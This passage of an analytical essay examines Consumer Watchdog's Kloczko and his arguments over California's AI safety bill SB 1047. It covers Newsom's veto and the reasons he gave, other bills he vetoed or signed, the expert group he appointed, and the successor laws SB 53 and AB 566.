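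These figures show that the industry had reason to expect a hearing. They do not show that it bought a signature:

- Companies cannot legally give money directly to candidates for Congress, so totals like these normally combine donations from a company's employees and its political action committee. A representative from Silicon Valley will have many tech workers among her donors whatever her views.
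- Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the money may follow the position.
- Kloczko's figure covers three of the eight signatories and only their largest donors. It does not give tech's share of everything they raised, or compare them with Democrats who stayed out of the dispute.
- Wiener represents San Francisco and, as Kloczko himself wrote in August, had a reputation as a pro-tech legislator. He wrote the bill.

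In the August letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the members argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also thought the bill focused on extreme scenarios, largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes, and endangered California's economy for very little gain in safety.

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly about the amended version. They welcomed the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They expected the bill to push developers to keep their models closed, and thought AI's national and international reach made it a matter for Congress.

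Some of the objections were weak. According to Lovely, the August letter claimed that the bill required companies to "adhere to" voluntary federal guidance, whereas the final text required them only to consider it. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener had already answered the argument for leaving the matter to Congress by pointing out that Congress had still not passed a data privacy law. The objection that testing methods were immature was more serious, and Anthropic partly shared it. But Anthropic concluded that the law should require companies to have a safety process and leave the details to them, which is roughly what the amended bill did.

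Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Kloczko described her only as its most high-profile Democratic opponent. The American Prospect wrote that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat. Critics could point to more than one possible motive. The Guardian op-ed cited her husband's large holdings in technology shares, while Brice noted that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat and might one day have to run against her daughter for it. Pelosi cited the congressional letter and the objections of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had argued that the bill would hurt smaller developers, and Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company.

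## How did he respond to Newsom's veto, and what happened next?

Kloczko blamed the veto on the power of technology companies and said little about the reasons Newsom gave for it. Newsom had also vetoed a browser privacy bill that Kloczko supported. Within about a year, Newsom signed narrower successors to both bills.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 chose which models to regulate by the amount and cost of the computing used to train them. He thought the law should consider how people use a system, including whether they use it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He complained that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false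 sense of security". He wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

In his official explanation, Newsom conceded to the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, the opposite of what several House Democrats had told him. He mentioned the risk to innovation only briefly and did not mention jail, China or startups, the subjects of most of the objections Kloczko had spent the summer answering.

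Newsom's point about smaller models is reasonable, but it is a better argument for adding to the bill than for vetoing it, since the veto left large models without these safety duties too. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. A badly aimed rule can have both faults. But the phrase "basic functions" made the bill's burden sound wider than it was, because SB 1047 would have had a lab test its model for critical harms, not for every routine task.

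### One veto among five

Kloczko replied the next day in a post for Consumer Watchdog. He wrote that the SB 1047 veto "stings the most", but he presented it as one of five decisions in which Newsom had sided with the industry. The other four bills were:

- AB 3048, which would have made browsers and mobile operating systems offer a setting that tells businesses not to sell or share the user's data. Newsom (2024) did not want to impose this on mobile operating systems, none of which had such a setting among the major ones.
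- AB 1949, which would have required consent before businesses used or shared the personal data of anyone under 18. Newsom (2024), in *AB 1949 Veto Message*, warned of unintended effects if businesses had to tell adults from minors whenever they collected data.
- AB 3061, which would have made manufacturers of self-driving cars report collisions and disengagements (when the automated system stops driving) during both testing and commercial use, according to CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024). In the message printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), Newsom called the timeline "infeasible" for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).
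- AB 2286, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, preferred draft DMV rules that would allow a gradual move to driverless trucks.

As evidence of a pattern, Kloczko noted that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, had opposed all five bills. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed all but AB 3061, and Kloczko wrote that Newsom had now "joined their team."

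The claim about AB 1949 is accurate. TechNet signed the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *AB 1949 (Wicks) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2020* (2024), which asked Newsom to veto the bill and argued that businesses would have to check every customer's age and collect more personal data to do it. Newsom raised a similar concern about separating adults from minors. He may have found the argument persuasive on its merits, but the similarity gives Kloczko's suspicion some support.

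Newsom had also told a reporter that SB 1047 was the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Kloczko did not use this remark, though it supports his point about access better than the list of vetoes does. The bill had well-known supporters too, including more than 125 entertainment figures who had urged Newsom to sign it and Elon Musk, whose backing Kloczko called "a weird twist".

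### The bills Newsom signed

Kloczko listed only vetoed bills. To show how often the industry got its way, he would also have needed to count the bills that TechNet and the Chamber opposed but Newsom signed.

Kloczko was responding to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release that advertised 17 newly signed AI bills but listed 18, the same number as in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. He acknowledged three of these bills: AB 2013, on disclosing training data; AB 2355, on AI in political advertisements; and SB 896, on risk analysis.

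Judging by the summaries in the release, only four of the 18 laws put new duties directly on AI developers or online platforms. They cover training data, labels for AI-generated content, election deepfakes and sexually explicit deepfakes. Most of the others regulate users of AI, such as health insurers and political campaigns, or assign work to state bodies. Kloczko was right that the total of 18 made Newsom look tougher on the industry than he had been. But the four laws are evidence against the view that Newsom simply does what technology companies want.

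Kloczko also understated the scope of SB 896, describing it as an analysis of "AI used by the state". According to the release, it requires the state's emergency office to assess threats that AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. That makes it the signed bill closest in subject to SB 1047, though it does not require AI companies to test their models.

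His defence of the vetoed bills also had gaps. He wrote that AB 1949 would have required parents to consent before businesses sold or shared the data of children under 13. The Chamber pointed out that California law already required this when a business knew the child's age. The bill would have added rules on collecting and using data, and strengthened protection for 16- and 17-year-olds. On AB 2286, he objected that current DMV rules did not require a safety driver in heavy autonomous vehicles with deployment permits, but Newsom said California still banned those vehicles altogether. Kloczko's criticism of the draft rules was fairer, because they did provide for driverless trucks.

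### The quote about Google

Kloczko's best-known remark from this period was about AB 3048, a browser bill, not SB 1047. In Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom’s Veto of Bill Allowing Consumers to Globally Opt Out*, he said he found it "troubling" how much influence Google and similar companies seemed to have with Newsom. About a week later, Davis used the quote in a MarTech article about the SB 1047 veto, *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation*. Davis mentioned the browser bill in the sentence before the quote, but a reader skimming the article could easily take it as a comment on AI safety.

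On AB 3048, Kloczko did answer part of Newsom's reasoning. Newsom had said that most browsers had an opt-out setting or accepted a plug-in that did the same job. Kloczko replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge had no such setting and together held nearly 90 percent of the market. He did not answer Newsom's main objection, which was about phones.

Later reporting strengthened his case against Google. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* found that the company had emailed small businesses in 2024 to rally them against AB 3048. It also reported that Google spent more on lobbying in California that year than in the previous 20 years combined, with AI regulation among its targets. This shows that Google lobbied hard, but it doesn't prove that the company changed Newsom's mind.

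### What Kloczko left unanswered

Kloczko's post on the SB 1047 veto did not discuss smaller models. The subject was difficult for him because he had reassured startups in July that the bill covered only models costing at least $100 million, and Newsom was now using that narrow scope as an argument against it. Kloczko could have replied that the largest models were a sensible place to start and that legislators could cover others later.

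Kloczko disputed Newsom's claim that its standards were stringent, describing the bill as "simply making companies test for safety." But he left out the ban on releasing dangerous models, so this was a weak rebuttal. He mostly argued about Newsom's motives, writing that the governor would have to "tackle corporate power" if he wanted to curb risky AI. Even if Newsom wanted to please technology companies, that would not make him wrong about smaller models. Kloczko also repeated his mistaken claim that Anthropic opposed the bill, and added that the company had lobbied the governor's office to kill it.

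Wiener also criticised corporate power, but he answered the veto message directly. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change the text. Newsom's office had offered several rounds of amendments to AB 2286, so Wiener had reason to ask why SB 1047 got different treatment. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, responded more like Kloczko. In the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", but also regretted losing a chance to widen access to AI technology.

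### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to help write new rules. Kloczko described it as "consisting of a professor who was against the bill" and who had founded her own AI startup, evidently meaning Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. He was right to point out her interest in the outcome, but the press release named two other leaders: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener, by contrast, said he looked forward to working with the group.

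The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but the group called for transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation of safety practices, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next AI bill. The group argued for making AI developers disclose their risk assessments, citing tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also found that evidence of AI models contributing to weapons risks had grown since its March draft, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

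The experts partly agreed with Newsom about the scope of regulation. They thought no single threshold was adequate for every AI system and warned that rules based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

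| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
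| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

For a lab that spent $150 million on computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $15 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework even if the violation causes no harm or imminent threat.

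This partly addresses Kloczko's accusation that companies made safety promises they did not want a law to enforce. It does less about his complaint that businesses "self-report", because legislators removed a plan for outside audits starting in 2030. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The committee described these changes as a response to opponents' concerns. In 2025 the industry's influence was easier to see in these amendments than in vetoes, where Kloczko had looked for it.

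SB 53 also raises doubts about how much Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 mattered. It uses the same operations threshold and adds a revenue test, the kind of rule his own experts had warned against. The Chamber and TechNet made this point in 2025, when they opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, although only the Legislature can adopt them. Newsom may have cared less about an imperfect threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter. If so, he objected partly to how much SB 1047 required, which his veto message barely discussed.

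Neither Kloczko nor Consumer Watchdog appears to have taken a public position on SB 53. Consumer Watchdog is not on the committee's list of supporters, but it was also missing from the SB 1047 lists, even though it wrote a support letter for that bill. Anthropic and the Transparency Coalition, which had called the amended SB 1047 a "lapdog", are both on the SB 53 list. Olle welcomed the new law in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

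### The browser bill returns

AB 3048 came back as AB 566, and Newsom signed it on 8 October 2025. The new bill covers browsers but not mobile operating systems, so it avoids the main objection in Newsom's veto message. Before the final vote, its author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, delayed its effective date until 2027 and added legal protection for browser makers. According to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*, a browser company is not liable if it sends the user's signal and a website ignores it.

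After the 2024 veto, Kloczko said that California had missed its chance to be the first state with such a rule. Bloomberg Government's *California Adds Browser Privacy Opt-Out Mandate* (2025) reported that it became the first anyway. Google had again organised small businesses against the bill, and the Chamber and TechNet had opposed it. Their opposition was not enough to secure a veto, so Newsom's objection to regulating phones looks more genuine than Kloczko had allowed.

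### Did regulation drive AI companies away?

When Newsom signed SB 53, he said California had proved that it could regulate while its AI industry "continues to thrive" (California Governor's Office, 2025). Kloczko had made much the same argument in July 2024. But Newsom spoke before the law took effect in January 2026, so his remark is not evidence of what it did. Since then, companies have had little time to relocate, and founders have had little time to start choosing other states.

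Even if the large labs stay for years, SB 53 will only partly test what opponents predicted about SB 1047. Anthropic told the committee that the new law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Companies have little reason to leave a state over rules they already meet, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. In the objections the committee printed, the Chamber and TechNet warned that SB 53 could chill innovation but did not predict that companies would leave.

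Some critics of SB 1047 had worried less that companies would leave California than that labs would withhold models from Californians or stop publishing open ones. If a lab stays in California under SB 53, that shows it can accept disclosure rules, but not how it would have responded to a law that could block a release.
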